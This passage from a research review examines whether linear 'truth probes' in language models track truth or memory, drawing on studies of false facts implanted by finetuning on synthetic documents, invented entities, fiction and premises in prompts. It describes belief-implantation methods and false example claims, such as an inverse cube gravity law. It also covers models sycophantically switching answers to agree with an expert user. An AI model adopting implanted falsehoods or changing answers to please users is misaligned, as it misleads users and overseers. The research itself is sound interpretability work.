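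Two other observations are harder to reconcile with the simplest version of the recall explanation. Training on a new claim doesn't necessarily erase the old fact. After Slocum and colleagues taught the reasoning model Qwen3-32B that cakes should bake at 450°F, its reasoning in one example included the common advice of 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F. If the old facts also remained available in the Llama model, the probe rejected facts that the model could still retrieve. This suggests that the signal depends on which answer the model settles on, as well as on whether an answer is stored. However, the replaced fact may have become harder to retrieve, and the two observations come from different models.

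Second, the probe didn't always accept claims that the model had learned. The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, so it had learned the claim. Yet when asked to find errors in a passage that stated the law, it could identify the law as false, and the probe was also least likely to accept egregious claims. If the direction only tracked memorized claims, training on 40,000 documents should have been enough. Conflict with the rest of the model's knowledge appears to matter, as the general explanation would predict. The recall explanation could still hold if the original training data contained the inverse square law far more often, leaving the older memory stronger. Slocum and colleagues' results don't rule this out.

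They also tried to implant the claims with a system prompt alone, and the same probe often classified them as true. This result is more directly relevant to the question because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights.

### A stricter probe for implanted falsehoods

A probe trained on general knowledge might miss some other difference between implanted falsehoods and real facts, so Slocum and colleagues trained a second kind of probe to tell them apart. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one copy of the smaller model Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they had not trained it on. They fitted the probe to layer 15 using questions on 59 of the 60 topics, labelled by what is true in reality, and tested it on the remaining topic. This "leave-one-out" test checks whether implanted falsehoods share a feature that the probe can detect even in falsehoods it was not trained on.

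Most of the implanted falsehoods had such a feature, and the probe correctly classified them as false. But it missed all the false claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the most plausible implanted claims are linearly indistinguishable from real knowledge. The test shows only that no direction learned from the other 59 topics identified these claims.

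We should expect the failure on after-cutoff claims, because the model's original training gave it no evidence against them. For the earlier events, the new documents may have outweighed what the model had already learned. It may also have learned little about them in the first place, since topics such as the collapse of Estonia's government in 2022 are fairly obscure for a model with 8 billion parameters.

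The probe's success doesn't show that the model disbelieves the claim. Slocum and colleagues broke a similar probe's direction down into features using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that expresses hidden states as combinations of simpler patterns. Some features responded to conspiracy theories or false statements about geography, as one would hope. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to words that describe things as normal. The synthetic documents often presented their claims as surprising, so the probe may have learned to detect this style and could flag a claim even if the model accepts it.

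### Recency and other traces of training

Implanted claims are also the last things a model learned, and a model's hidden states reflect the order in which it learned things. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one after another. They replaced each name with a random string so the model couldn't connect the person with anything it had already learned. When they averaged the hidden states for each set, the six averages fell in training order along one direction.

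A linear probe could distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for names not used to train it. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model again on one of the earlier sets, that set moved to the recent end. A further 30 passes through all the sets mixed together reduced the probe's accuracy to about 63% but didn't eliminate the signal. Names the model had never seen fell at one end of the same direction, and names it had just seen fell at the other.

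This last result is a problem for any truth probe on implanted facts. True statements in a probe's training set are more likely than false ones to resemble the model's own training data, so the probe could partly learn to detect familiarity. Implanted claims would then score highly because the model had just been trained on them. Such a signal is close to what the recall explanation describes.

Slocum and colleagues' standard test limits the problem by using two answers to the same question. The recency of the topic therefore can't explain why the probe classifies one answer as true and the other as false. The familiarity of an answer still could, because the synthetic documents repeat the inverse cube law in many forms.

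In the stricter test, the 20 implanted true facts served as a control. They were as recent as the false ones and came from the same kind of document, so a probe that treated all recent or synthetic material as false would misclassify them. When Slocum and colleagues left these true facts out of the probe's training data, the probe detected more of the false claims about earlier events, and only two of the five still passed as true to a substantial degree. The training process had therefore left detectable traces, and the probe used them when its training data included no true facts with the same traces.

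Such traces can appear even in text unrelated to the implanted claim. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' hidden states before and after specialized training, over the first five tokens of random web text. For a model trained on false claims about cake baking, the average difference corresponded to words such as "culinary". Adding this difference to the model's hidden states made it produce text about baking in response to unrelated requests. The tests covered 33 specially trained models, 20 of them trained on synthetic documents.

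A constant shift of this kind can't by itself produce the pattern in the standard test, because it moves the hidden states of both answers by the same amount. It can raise or lower both scores but can't reverse their order. The shift is more likely to affect the stricter test, because its traces may differ between topics. In the 2025 experiments, mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the shift. Slocum and colleagues mixed in ordinary text when they implanted one claim at a time, but left it out to save computation when they implanted 40 facts at once.

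### Blurring real and invented entities

Implanting a claim can also change how a model treats things the documents never mention. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, measured this with three groups of names: real entities such as penicillin, famous fictional ones such as the Tyrell Corporation, and made-up ones such as the drug tavoxidine. They asked the model whether each was real or fictional and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They also trained linear truth probes on unrelated factual statements and applied them to statements that the entities exist.

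The models had learned from synthetic documents that described an unusual trait, such as a tendency to promote themselves. Before this training, Qwen3-14B's average probability of "real" was 87 percentage points higher for real entities than for made-up ones. Afterward, it was 31 points higher. For the fictional Tyrell Corporation, the probability rose from 3% to 53%.

The truth probe showed a similar change. Before the training, it gave statements about real entities an average probability of 76% and statements about made-up ones 45%. Afterwards, the averages were 60% and 50%, and the gap had narrowed from 30.0 to 9.7 points. The change came mostly from lower scores for real entities, whereas the direct questions mainly showed made-up entities gaining credibility.

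A truth probe's output on an implanted claim may therefore partly reflect a general decline in the model's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This can't fully explain Slocum and colleagues' results, because a model that had only become less discriminating would not consistently reject the original facts. As a precaution, they also began each synthetic document with a special tag, which the model saw but did not learn to produce. Nutter and colleagues tested such tags in Qwen3-14B and found that they lowered the average belief in made-up entities from 59% to 28% and in fictional ones from 52% to 26%. The tags also weakened the trait that the documents were meant to teach.

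Nutter and colleagues propose another solution, called grafting. They train the base model, which has not yet learned to act as an assistant, on the synthetic documents, then add the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant. In Qwen3-14B, this left the truth probe's gap at 18.6 points, about twice as wide as after the usual procedure. Researchers who want to study a new fact without disturbing the rest of the model's knowledge should therefore also measure statements unrelated to that fact.

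### Accepting a fact without storing it

All these experiments put the new claim into the weights. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, instead trained a model to accept whatever fact appears in a special tag in its prompt. They generated about ten thousand false facts and between 200 and 500 documents about each. During training, the tag contained a fact and was followed by a document about it, so the model learned to write as though tagged facts were true. They then tested the model on facts absent from its training. Training had taught the model to rely on the tag but had not put these test facts into its weights.

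The main measure was the belief rate, the share of responses in which the model acts on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. For simple questions about unseen facts, the rate rose from 0.09 in the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably raised the rate. On false facts from two public datasets, the rate was lower but still rose with the number of training facts.

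Some of this increase in the belief rate occurred because the model stopped saying where the facts came from, not necessarily because it became more willing to accept them. When the original model went along with a tagged fact, it almost always named the source, and Sutradhar and Roger counted such responses as failures.

This may also be why facts about events after the cutoff did worse here than implanted facts on every test, although Slocum and colleagues found them among the easiest claims to implant. Sutradhar and Roger suggest that the model attributes these facts to the prompt because it has no memory of the events. A model can accept a fact completely and still correctly report that it came from the prompt, so the worse results aren't evidence that the model represents later events as less true.

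Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's hidden states with a Jacobian lens, which translates hidden states from the middle layers into the words they make more likely in the output. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared while the model processed an answer based on the tagged fact. In the original model, these words were much more prominent when the fact was false than when it was true. In the trained model, they were as weak for false facts as for true ones. In a comparison model that had learned one false claim from synthetic documents, the words appeared for other false claims but not for the one it had learned.

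This is evidence that a model can stop representing a false claim as false without having memorized that claim. It's limited evidence about truth directions because the lens counts words associated with falsity and may miss a truth signal not linked to such words. The comparison with the original model was also uneven. That model usually wouldn't write an answer that treated the false fact as its own knowledge, so Sutradhar and Roger had it process answers written by the trained model. This unfamiliar text may have caused some of the signs of falsity in the original model.

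On Nutter and colleagues' questions about real and fictional entities, the model trained with this method kept most of its original ability to tell them apart, while the models trained on a single implanted fact lost much of it. A truth probe on this model could therefore test new claims with less interference from changes to the model's other knowledge. But a positive result would show what a model can learn to do with tagged facts, and an ordinary model might treat the same claims differently.

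## Fictional worlds and invented entities

Fiction and invented names provide claims that aren't true of the real world, so researchers can test a truth direction on them without retraining the model. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" describes something that never happened, but the story probably appears many times in a large model's training data. Such claims separate reality from canon (what is true within a story), but they don't rule out memorization. "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" rules it out as far as possible, because a program made up both names. But unless something else, such as a passage about Norminsk, supplies the facts, the claim is neither true nor false, and a probe can't be right or wrong about it.

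### Truth within familiar stories

Ying and colleagues tested fiction as one of five kinds of truth. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the claims for every kind except ethics, and the researchers removed poor ones by hand. This left about 1,200 claims of each kind, half true and half false. The ethical claims came from an existing dataset.

| Kind of truth | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
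| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c | If a = b and b = c, then a never equals c |
| Fictional | Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers | Captain America's real name is Tony Stark |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |

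Ying and colleagues presented each claim, except the ethical ones, as Llama 3.3 70B's reply to "Please tell me a fact", with no mention of fiction. They averaged the hidden states over the reply and fitted logistic regression probes. A probe trained on any one kind of claim had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out claims of that kind and transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

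The success on fiction shows that the direction doesn't track only what is true of the actual world. Captain America doesn't exist, so in the actual world neither name is his secret identity, and a probe that tracked only actual truth would not be expected to rank "Steve Rogers" above "Tony Stark". A failure to identify fiction probably doesn't explain the result, since Qwen3-14B identified the Tyrell Corporation as fictional before Nutter and colleagues trained it further.

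But transfer to fiction doesn't favour the general explanation over the recall explanation. The model's training data almost certainly links Captain America with Steve Rogers many times, so the claim matches a memorized association just as "Paris is in France" does. The comparison account also predicts the transfer, because the model can retrieve "Steve Rogers" and check the stated name against it. Poulis and colleagues found truth directions reliable mainly for factual recall. Success on well-known stories is consistent with that finding if recall includes facts about fiction.

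Harder fictional claims could at least separate canon from popular association. In Mary Shelley's novel, Frankenstein is the scientist, but people often give the name to his monster. Logical claims may not be a better test of whether the signal extends beyond memory, because many of those in this dataset, such as the rule about a, b and c, are textbook sentences that the model could also have memorized.

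### Answers that please the user

The probes failed on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user. Ying and colleagues first asked the model multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics from MMLU. They then repeated each question, adding a biography that described the user as an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, and an answer from that user. The model switched to the user's answer in 8.5% of cases. For comparison, they used the same question and biography but had the user state the model's original answer. The model agreed with the user in both versions but changed its answer only in the first.

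Probes trained on the five kinds of truth barely distinguished the changed answers from the unchanged ones, with an AUROC of about 0.55. If the expert had persuaded the model, a general truth direction would score both answers as true, so a result near chance would be correct. But if the model still favoured its original answer and was only agreeing with the expert, the direction failed to detect the difference. The reply format may also have contributed to the low AUROC, because in a sentence such as "I believe the best answer is (A)", a single letter stands for the whole claim.

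Training the model as an assistant seems to widen the gap. In Llama 70B, probes trained on every kind except ethics had an AUROC of 0.74 on agreeable answers in the base version and 0.62 in the assistant version. The base version's score is still far below the probes' usual performance, so assistant training can't be the whole cause.

In another dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the reply was a true or a false statement. Ying and colleagues labeled the true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe trained with these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds. Reversing the probe's scores would give 0.72, so it had partly learned literal truth, which the labels had reversed.

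### What a joint probe can show

Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did about as well on each dataset as the best probe for that dataset. They take this as evidence that some directions are common to all the datasets.

However, a direction that works in every setting needn't represent a single notion of truth. Suppose true and false statements put hidden states at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while honest and merely agreeable answers put them at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained only on the statements would use the direction (1, 0) and score every answer 0, for an AUROC of 0.5. A probe trained on both sets could use (1, 1), which scores true statements and honest answers +1 and false statements and merely agreeable answers −1. This probe classifies every example correctly even though it combines two unrelated signals.

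Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that a general direction may be a sum of narrower ones. The joint probe also can't be tracking literal truth alone, because to succeed on the dishonest-person data it has to score false statements above true ones, and on all the other data it has to do the opposite.

### Comparing the directions

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, and some have taken values near zero as evidence that a model has several separate notions of truth. Ying and colleagues show that this comparison can mislead. The hidden states they studied contain 8,192 numbers but vary appreciably along fewer than 200 directions, so two probes can have very different weights along the remaining directions and still produce the same classifications.

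They therefore weight the comparison by $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the test data, which describes how much the hidden states vary in each direction. For weight vectors $w_A$ and $w_B$, the similarity is

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

Suppose the data have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The weight vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so the probes look nearly opposed. Their weighted similarity is 0.91/1.09, or about 0.83, because the data vary little along the axis on which the probes disagree.

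Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is a good reason to distrust conclusions drawn from ordinary cosines. The result explains less about why probes transfer, because the weighted similarity is the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. One of the probes was trained on the test domain and separates its statements almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with that probe's scores will separate them too.

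### Removing shared directions

To find directions of differing generality, Ying and colleagues fitted a probe to all the datasets, removed its direction from the hidden states, and fitted another to what remained. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, removing it turns a hidden state $h$ into

$$h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v.$$

The first direction they found was between 85% and 100% accurate on every dataset, and several later ones also worked on many datasets. After removing these directions and others shared by smaller groups of datasets, they fitted probes to each dataset separately. Most of the resulting directions were accurate on the dataset they were fitted to and close to chance on the others.

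After removing directions shared more widely, Ying and colleagues extracted six shared by definitional, empirical and fictional claims. A model learns all three kinds of claim mostly by memorizing them, whereas it can judge some logical claims by their form. We would expect such shared directions if part of the truth signal came from comparing claims with memory. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers chose the groups and the three kinds of claim also resemble each other in wording.

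A separate experiment erased all the linear information about one kind of truth. Probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data, but each stopped transferring to some datasets while still transferring to others. The kinds of truth therefore seem to overlap in several ways, with no single direction responsible for all the transfer.

Narrow directions were also better for steering the model. Ying and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and 1,024 factual questions, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. On average, intervening along a narrow direction raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one by 0.05, while intervening along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If these are natural logarithms, the narrow directions raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5% and the general direction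 lowered them by about 7%. The effects are small, and the narrow directions had an advantage because most of them came from factual datasets like the test itself, while the general direction also had to fit the agreeable answers.

### How researchers invent entities

To remove memorized facts altogether, researchers need names that sound real but refer to nothing. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad generated cities, countries, drugs, diseases and English nouns with a Markov chain, a process that chooses each step using only the one before it. They split real names into overlapping groups of letters, two at a time for countries and three for everything else. The probability of moving from group $i$ to group $j$ is its share of all the moves from $i$ in the real names:

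$$T(j\mid i)=\frac{\text{count}(i\to j)}{\sum_x \text{count}(i\to x)}.$$

If the group "nsk" occurs in eight real city names and ends six of them, the generator will end a name after "nsk" with probability 0.75. The generated names have the letter patterns of real ones, and some turn out to be real. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore checked each name against databases or with language tools, then searched the web for it. They rejected city and drug names that differed from a real one by only a letter or two.

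| Type of name | Generated | Left after first check | Left after web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 500 | 310 | 219 |
| Country | 250 | 238 | 138 |
| Drug | 500 | 315 | 243 |
| Disease | 200 | 181 | 131 |

They checked invented nouns against English word lists instead, which left 3,305 of 4,000. Finally, they paired the names at random in sentences with the same form as the real ones, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and included negated versions.

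The checks introduced at least one difference between real and invented names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad kept a real drug only if a biomedical language tool recognized its name as a chemical, and an invented drug only if the tool did not. A probe could therefore identify many of the invented drugs because their names look less like chemical names.

The checks also can't prove that a name was absent from a model's training data. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) use the same datasets in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* and note that they can't see everything the models were trained on. They describe the invented claims as deliberately unfamiliar and warn against treating them as a direct test of absence from training. The names are also now public, so they may well appear in the training data of later models.

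### Neither true nor false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that a probe needs a third label, "neither", for claims whose truth can't be determined from the model's knowledge. Even a claim about a real city's location can get this label if the model never learned where the city is.

A two-way probe is trained only on true and false statements, so it does not necessarily score statements about invented entities halfway between the two. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0.9, 3). The probe uses only the first axis, so it gives the invented statements a score of 0.9 and classifies them as true, even though they lie far from the true statements on the second axis.

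Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters. They used three kinds of probe that classify statements as true or false, and added conformal prediction so that the probes could abstain. This method uses a separate set of labelled statements to decide which labels are credible for a new one. If both labels were credible, or neither was, the claim counted as neither true nor false. The probes still often classified invented claims confidently as true or false. In the model that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed by hand, claims about an unknown subject scored between known truths and known falsehoods, but pretrained models evidently don't always represent unfamiliar claims this way.

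This misplacement means that a confident probe score can't show that a model represents a claim as true or false. It isn't evidence against a general truth direction, because the probes' training gave no information about where invented claims lie. AUROC can't measure the misplacement, since it compares true statements with false ones and the invented claims are neither.

### What the third class represents

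Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained probes on all three classes. Their main method fits one classifier for each class, finds the words in a sentence that carry the strongest signal, and refits the classifier to those words. It then combines the three classifiers' scores into probabilities. This probe was much better than the two-way probes at sorting claims into the three classes, and it transferred better between cities, drugs and word meanings. A simpler three-way classifier that used only the last token did about as well on its own dataset, so much of the advantage over two-way probes probably came from training on invented claims, which the two-way probes had never seen.

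Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude from the three-way probes that truth and falsehood are not opposite ends of one axis. The "is true" and "is false" directions scored 1.93 on a measure of how many dimensions they span, where 1 would mean a single axis and 2 would mean two fully independent ones.

But including a third class can produce this result by itself. Suppose true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 3), so that truth and falsehood are exact opposites. If each direction is the average of its own class minus the average of the other two, "is true" is (1.5, −1.5) and "is false" is (−1.5, −1.5), which are at right angles. Both directions tilt away from the line between true and false statements because each also has to separate its class from the invented ones.

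It is also unclear what the "neither" signal represents. Every claim in that class contains made-up names, and no claim in the other classes does. A probe could therefore identify the class very well by detecting unfamiliar words, even if the model has no representation of an undecided question. Models may well have a signal for unfamiliarity, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that hidden states differ between unseen names and recently learned ones. Transfer from invented cities to invented drugs doesn't rule out this explanation, since both have unfamiliar names. A better test would use familiar words in claims the model can't judge, such as whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad themselves suggest using events from after a model's training.

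### Counting invented claims as true

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared invented claims directly with familiar fiction. They added fictional statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" and "Snozzberry is a type of berry" to the three datasets, drawing on lists of fictional places and medicines, Roald Dahl's made-up words, and the constructed languages Dothraki and Na'vi. They also generated new names from the letter patterns of the fictional ones, so that unusual spelling alone would be less likely to explain any difference.

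One check on familiarity was the probability each model gave to a statement's key words. On average, this probability was lower for fictional statements than for real ones, whether true or false, but higher than for both sets of invented ones.

Dies and colleagues then asked what happens to ordinary true statements when fictional or invented ones also count as true. In the probe version, they trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then moved another group, such as the invented claims, into the "true" class and retrained the probe. The language model and its hidden states stayed the same and only the probe's boundary between the classes moved, so this version can't show a change in how the model represents any statement.

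Their measure is the retraction rate. If $B$ is the set of true statements that the first probe accepts and $R$ the subset that the retrained probe rejects, the rate is

$$\rho_R = \frac{|R|}{|B|}.$$

Across 21 models, the median rates were below 2% for cities, 4% for drugs and 8% for word meanings. Relabelling invented claims often moved the boundary at least as much as relabelling fiction, but which had the larger effect varied between datasets. The comparison was also uneven because the city data contains 1,752 invented statements of the original kind but only 700 fictional ones, and relabelling more statements could move the boundary further.

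The effects were much larger when Dies and colleagues used prompts. They put 100 fictional or invented statements before a real one and asked the models whether the real statement was true, false or neither. The table shows the median share of true statements that models accepted without the added text but not with it.

| Statements in the prompt | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, patterned on real names | 51% | 49% |
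| Invented, patterned on fictional names | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional and true in canon | 17% | 29% |

Each prompt contained the same number of statements, so the uneven size of the datasets doesn't explain these differences. Models may have become more inclined to reject any statement that followed many invented ones, since "false" and "neither" both counted as giving up a belief. The added statements also sometimes led models to accept true statements they had previously rejected, but invented statements tended to do this less often than fictional ones, which fits this explanation. Whatever the cause, a prompt full of unfamiliar names can change answers about familiar facts, and experiments that introduce invented entities need to allow for that.

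### A graded measure of stability

In their 2026 work, Dies and colleagues measured the stability of individual beliefs. For a statement $P$ that a model accepts, they take every other statement $x$ that the model doesn't reject, including invented ones, and estimate the probability of $P$ given $x$. The stability of $P$ is

$$\gamma(P)=\frac{\text{number of } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P\mid x)>t}{\text{number of } x}.$$

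The threshold $t$ is the lowest probability among the statements the model accepts. If a belief is tested against 1,212 other statements and stays above the threshold for 970 of them, its stability is 0.80.

To estimate these probabilities, Dies and colleagues ran sentences of the form "Given $x$, $P$" through the model and applied a probe trained on such sentences. Unlike the earlier relabelling, this changes the hidden states, because the model reads $x$ before $P$. Across 12 models, the median average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for word meanings. How strongly a model accepted a statement presented alone typically predicted less than half of the variation in stability.

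The stability scores are hard to interpret. Dies and colleagues trained the probe to classify "Given x, P" as true whenever $P$ is true and $x$ is either true or invented, so a perfect probe would give every true belief a stability of 1. A lower score may mean that unrelated text disturbs the model's representation of $P$, but it may also come from the probe's own errors.

Invented claims don't seem to be the main source of the differences between datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe classified about 48% of the statements used as $x$ as neither true nor false in the city data, 60% in the word data and 33% in the drug data. Yet the drug data had the lowest typical stability across models. Scoring real and invented $x$ separately would show more directly whether unfamiliar claims disturb beliefs.

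Dies and colleagues also checked the measure against the models' answers. They paired beliefs of similar strength but different stability, then challenged the model three times with questions such as "Are you sure about that?" In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, the model's confidence in its original answer moved more, on average, for the less stable beliefs. The 95% confidence interval for this difference was entirely above zero in only 11 of those 30. The measure therefore seems to capture something about how firmly a model holds a belief, but the effect is small and often uncertain. The measure also doesn't test whether a truth direction responds to new information, because the invented statements have no bearing on the beliefs they accompany.

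## Premises supplied in the prompt

A premise bears on the claim that follows it, unlike the invented statements in Dies and colleagues' prompts, and can supply information that the model's weights don't contain. Suppose a prompt begins "In 2024, engineers moved the Eiffel Tower to Tokyo" and continues "The Eiffel Tower is in Japan". The recall explanation predicts that the second sentence will score as false, because the model's memory links the tower with Paris. If the model accepts the premise, the sentence should score as true under the general explanation.

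### Three targets for a probe

A probe could track whether a statement is true in the world, true given the premise, or consistent with the prompt's instructions. The table shows how each kind of probe would score "The Eiffel Tower is in Japan" after four prompts.

| Prompt | Truth in the world | Truth given the premise | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No premise, asks for true statements | Low | Low | Low |
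| No premise, asks for false statements | Low | Low | High |
| Tokyo premise, asks for statements that agree with it | Low | High | High |
| Tokyo premise, asks for statements that contradict it | Low | High | Low |

A high score after the Tokyo premise is a success if the probe is meant to check whether an answer agrees with a passage, but a failure if it is meant to catch misinformation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* similarly accepts following a false passage when the task is to stick to the passage, but not when it is to be factually correct.

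A low score is also hard to interpret, because the model may not have accepted the premise. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested how often 31 models answer from memory when the prompt contradicts it. The prompts stated a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the capital. On average, the models gave the memorized capital 30% of the time, and larger models tended to do so more often (rank correlation 0.48). A model can also follow a premise because it has no competing memory. The smaller models rarely gave memorized answers about who wrote a book, but they couldn't name the writer without a false premise either.

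Small changes to the prompt had large effects. In Qwen3-14B, rewording the question changed the rate of memorized answers by up to 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the premise and the question raised the share of answers that followed the premise from 29% to 93%. The same text often had the opposite effect in newer models. Training can also change whether a model accepts a premise. Sutradhar and Roger taught a model to accept most of the facts placed in a special tag. Researchers who probe a model after a premise therefore need to check how it answers with exactly the same prompt.

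Fouilhé and colleagues also translated the hidden states at each layer into predictions of the next word. A clear preference for either the memorized or the stated capital appeared only in the second half of the layers. Researchers often apply truth probes to middle layers, where this preference may not yet have formed.

### Supporting, contradicting and irrelevant premises

Slocum and colleagues' probe often classified a claim as true when it appeared only in a system prompt. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) examined the effect of premises more systematically in Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Each test paired a premise with a hypothesis that it supported or contradicted.

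The pairs of premises and hypotheses came from two datasets, EntailmentBank and SNLI. EntailmentBank covers school science, so the model may have memorized the answers. One prompt contains the question of whether New York has its shortest days in December or June, followed by the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere. SNLI contains descriptions of pictures that the model isn't shown. In one pair, the premise "Four children are playing in some water" supports the hypothesis "The children are wet", which the model couldn't judge from memorized facts alone.

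The prompt labelled each premise "correct" or "incorrect", and the hypothesis ended with one of the same two words. Schouten and colleagues ran both endings through the model and recorded the hidden state over the final word. If $p(x^+)$ is the probe's output for the ending "correct" and $p(x^-)$ its output for "incorrect", the probability assigned to the hypothesis is

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + p(x^+) - p(x^-)\right).$$

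Some probes were trained on hypotheses with no premises, and others on hypotheses that followed affirmed premises. The probes trained without premises are closer to ordinary truth probes.

The premise effect is the change in this probability when the prompt affirms the premise:

$$PE = p(h;q^+) - p(h).$$

Schouten and colleagues then measured four kinds of error as multiples of this effect. Here $\tilde q$ is the premise with its characters replaced at random, $q'$ is an unrelated premise, and $q^-$ is the original premise labelled "incorrect".

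| Score | Formula | Behaviour it penalizes |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | $\lvert p(h;\tilde q)-p(h)\rvert / \lvert PE\rvert$ | Reacting to random characters |
| E2 | $\lvert p(h;q')-p(h)\rvert / \lvert PE\rvert$ | Reacting to an unrelated premise |
| E3 | $\max\{(p(h;q^-)-p(h))/PE,\ 0\}$ | Treating a denied premise as though it were affirmed |
| E4 | $\lvert p(h;q^-)-p(h;q^+)\rvert / \lvert PE\rvert$ | Changing the verdict when the prompt denies the premise |

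Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.50 alone, 0.80 after its premise and 0.65 after an unrelated premise. The premise effect is 0.30 and E2 is 0.5. If denying the premise gives a probability of 0.56, E3 is 0.2 and E4 is 0.8. E3 and E4 can't both be zero, because they measure departures from opposite ideals. E3 should be zero for a model that treats the prompt as true, and E4 should be zero for a model that relies on its own estimate of whether the premise is true.

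The next table gives average probabilities for Llama-2-7B, using logistic regression at the most accurate layer for each kind of training.

| Dataset and probe training | Supported, premise affirmed | Supported, premise denied | Contradicted, premise affirmed | Contradicted, premise denied | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, no premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
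| EntailmentBank, with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| SNLI, no premises | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| SNLI, with premises | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

For probes trained without premises, E1 and E2 are close to 1, meaning that random characters or an unrelated sentence typically moved the hypothesis about as far as the real premise did. These scores ignore the direction of the change, so irrelevant text may push hypotheses up and down at random. The scores can become very large when the real premise has little effect, although Schouten and colleagues limited this by trimming extreme values. The model's own preference for "correct" or "incorrect" was about as sensitive to irrelevant text on EntailmentBank (0.96 and 0.90), so the sensitivity doesn't come only from the probes.

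### What happens when the prompt denies the premise

The EntailmentBank results seem at first to refute the recall explanation. Denying the premise lowered the probe's score for supported hypotheses from 0.78 to 0.59 and raised its score for contradicted ones from 0.24 to 0.41, although the model's memorized facts were the same both times. The probe can't just be copying the premise's label, because copying "incorrect" would lower the scores of both kinds of hypothesis.

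But a model could produce this pattern without inferring anything from the premise. EntailmentBank's premises are true, so labelling one "incorrect" puts a false claim in the prompt. Ravfogel and colleagues found that false statements in a prompt make a model less confident in what it has memorized. That would move both kinds of hypothesis towards 0.5, as happened here.

SNLI helps separate the two possibilities because the model hasn't memorized the pictures and so can't recognize a denied description as false. In this dataset, denying the premise had almost no effect on the probe trained without premises. Supported hypotheses went from 0.67 to 0.71 and contradicted ones from 0.31 to 0.28, both slightly in the wrong direction. The probe trained with premises shifted in the right direction, but only by 9 points.

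Word overlap may explain much of the SNLI result. A premise about children and water makes "The children are wet" a natural continuation whether the prompt affirms or denies that premise. SNLI hypotheses also contain clues to their labels, and one unsupervised probe was 63% accurate despite being almost insensitive to premises. But even an ideal reader might not change the verdict much, because denying that four children are playing in water doesn't rule out three wet children.

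Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made the verdicts in OLMo-7B's later layers depend more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied the premise. Schouten and colleagues suggest that such training makes a model more likely to represent the prompt's assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

### Moving the premise along the direction

Schouten and colleagues also changed the hidden states of Llama-2-13B directly. For premises that the prompt had affirmed, they moved the states in layers 8 to 14 towards "false" along a probe's direction. They changed only the states at the premise's label and the full stop after it, then used the same direction to measure the hypothesis.

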